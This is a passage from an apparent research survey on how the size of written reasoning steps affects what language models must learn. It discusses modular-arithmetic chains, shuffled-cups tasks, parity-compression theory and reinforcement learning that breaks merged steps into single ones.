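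However, one written step takes several forward passes, one for each token. In the string task, each line contains the current word, a description of the rewrite and the new word. The network could work out "bc" while it writes the first part of the line and use it a few tokens later, much as DeepSeek V3 used filler. The old components might then be enough, and the model would only have learned not to write down a result. The role of consecutive rewrites in pretraining fits this view, since it suggests that the network already had part of what it needed.

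Of the three possibilities, a memorized macro would most weaken the selection-only claim, because it is an operation dedicated to one combination. A general ability to leave results unwritten would be closer to routing, since it could apply to many pairs of rules.

Researchers could tell them apart by finding the components that the trained model needs for "ae" to "c" and switching them off. If the model then also fails at "bae" to "a", the macro still uses the old primitive; if it still succeeds, the network has stored the macro separately. Researchers could also keep certain pairs of rules apart during reinforcement learning and see whether the model merges them the first time they occur together.

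A defender of the claim can also attribute macros to the token limit, since solutions to the harder problems that used only primitive rewrites would exceed it and never be rewarded. But merging steps also leaves fewer chances for mistakes, so macros could be useful even with plenty of room. Training the same model with a much higher limit would show whether they still appear.

### How step size changes what a model has to learn

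Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, controlled the size of the steps directly. Their problems are chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. Suppose a problem starts with 1 and asks the model to multiply by 3, multiply by 4, multiply by 2 and subtract 1. The training solutions came in three formats:

| Format | Written solution |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3, 3 × 4 = 12, 12 × 2 = 1, 1 − 1 = 0 |
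| Composed, in pairs | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Implicit, in pairs | 3 × 4 = 12, 1 − 1 = 0 |

The composed format names every operation but leaves out half the results. The implicit format also leaves out half the operations, so no written step produces the 3 in "3 × 4". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on problems with up to 104.

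The more operations a step combined, the more training examples the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Training on 6,000 examples 64 times instead of once helped models that learned composed steps but harmed models that learned implicit steps, probably because the latter memorized the examples.

Large steps can still work well once a model has learned them. On problems with 96 operations, Llama-3.2-3B solved 91 percent with composed steps and 79 percent with explicit ones. Qwen2.5-3B did slightly better with explicit steps, solving 94 percent compared with 92 percent with composed ones.

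Much more training may not help if nothing in the data shows how to work through a merged step. He, Fan and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the shuffled-cups task to write only every second arrangement, every fourth, and so on, and none of them did better than chance. Yet transformers of the same size could follow about 30 shuffles in a single pass if training gave them the correct arrangement at every position. The models that failed were therefore deep enough to combine two shuffles, but they didn't learn how.

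*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) offers a theoretical reason by proving that, for parity problems, the training signal for skipping steps shrinks exponentially with the number skipped. A model can still learn to jump from "Louvre" to "Europe" because a simple association connects them, but arithmetic has no such shortcut. The size of the numbers also matters. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring results in the grid task, so that one step could require up to three rounds of comparing and adding, the model still got one- and two-digit values right but almost never larger ones.

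Reinforcement learning can also break merged steps apart. After learning only steps with two operations, the models of Matsutani and colleagues scored close to the 4 percent expected from guessing on problems with an odd number of operations, where one operation is left over. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, rewarding only the final answer. The models learned to handle the leftover operation and could solve many longer problems with an odd number of operations, up to 103.

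The models' solutions grew sharply longer when the reward began to rise, then shortened again later. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models first wrote out every operation separately, then went back to handling them in pairs, with a single step only for any operation left over. The 2,048-token limit left ample room for single steps on problems of this length, so lack of space probably didn't cause the return to pairs.

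This is easier to reconcile with the selection-only claim than the macros are. The fine-tuning data never included a single operation by itself, but models like Qwen2.5-3B could surely multiply two small numbers before fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning only had to teach them when to use that primitive alone.
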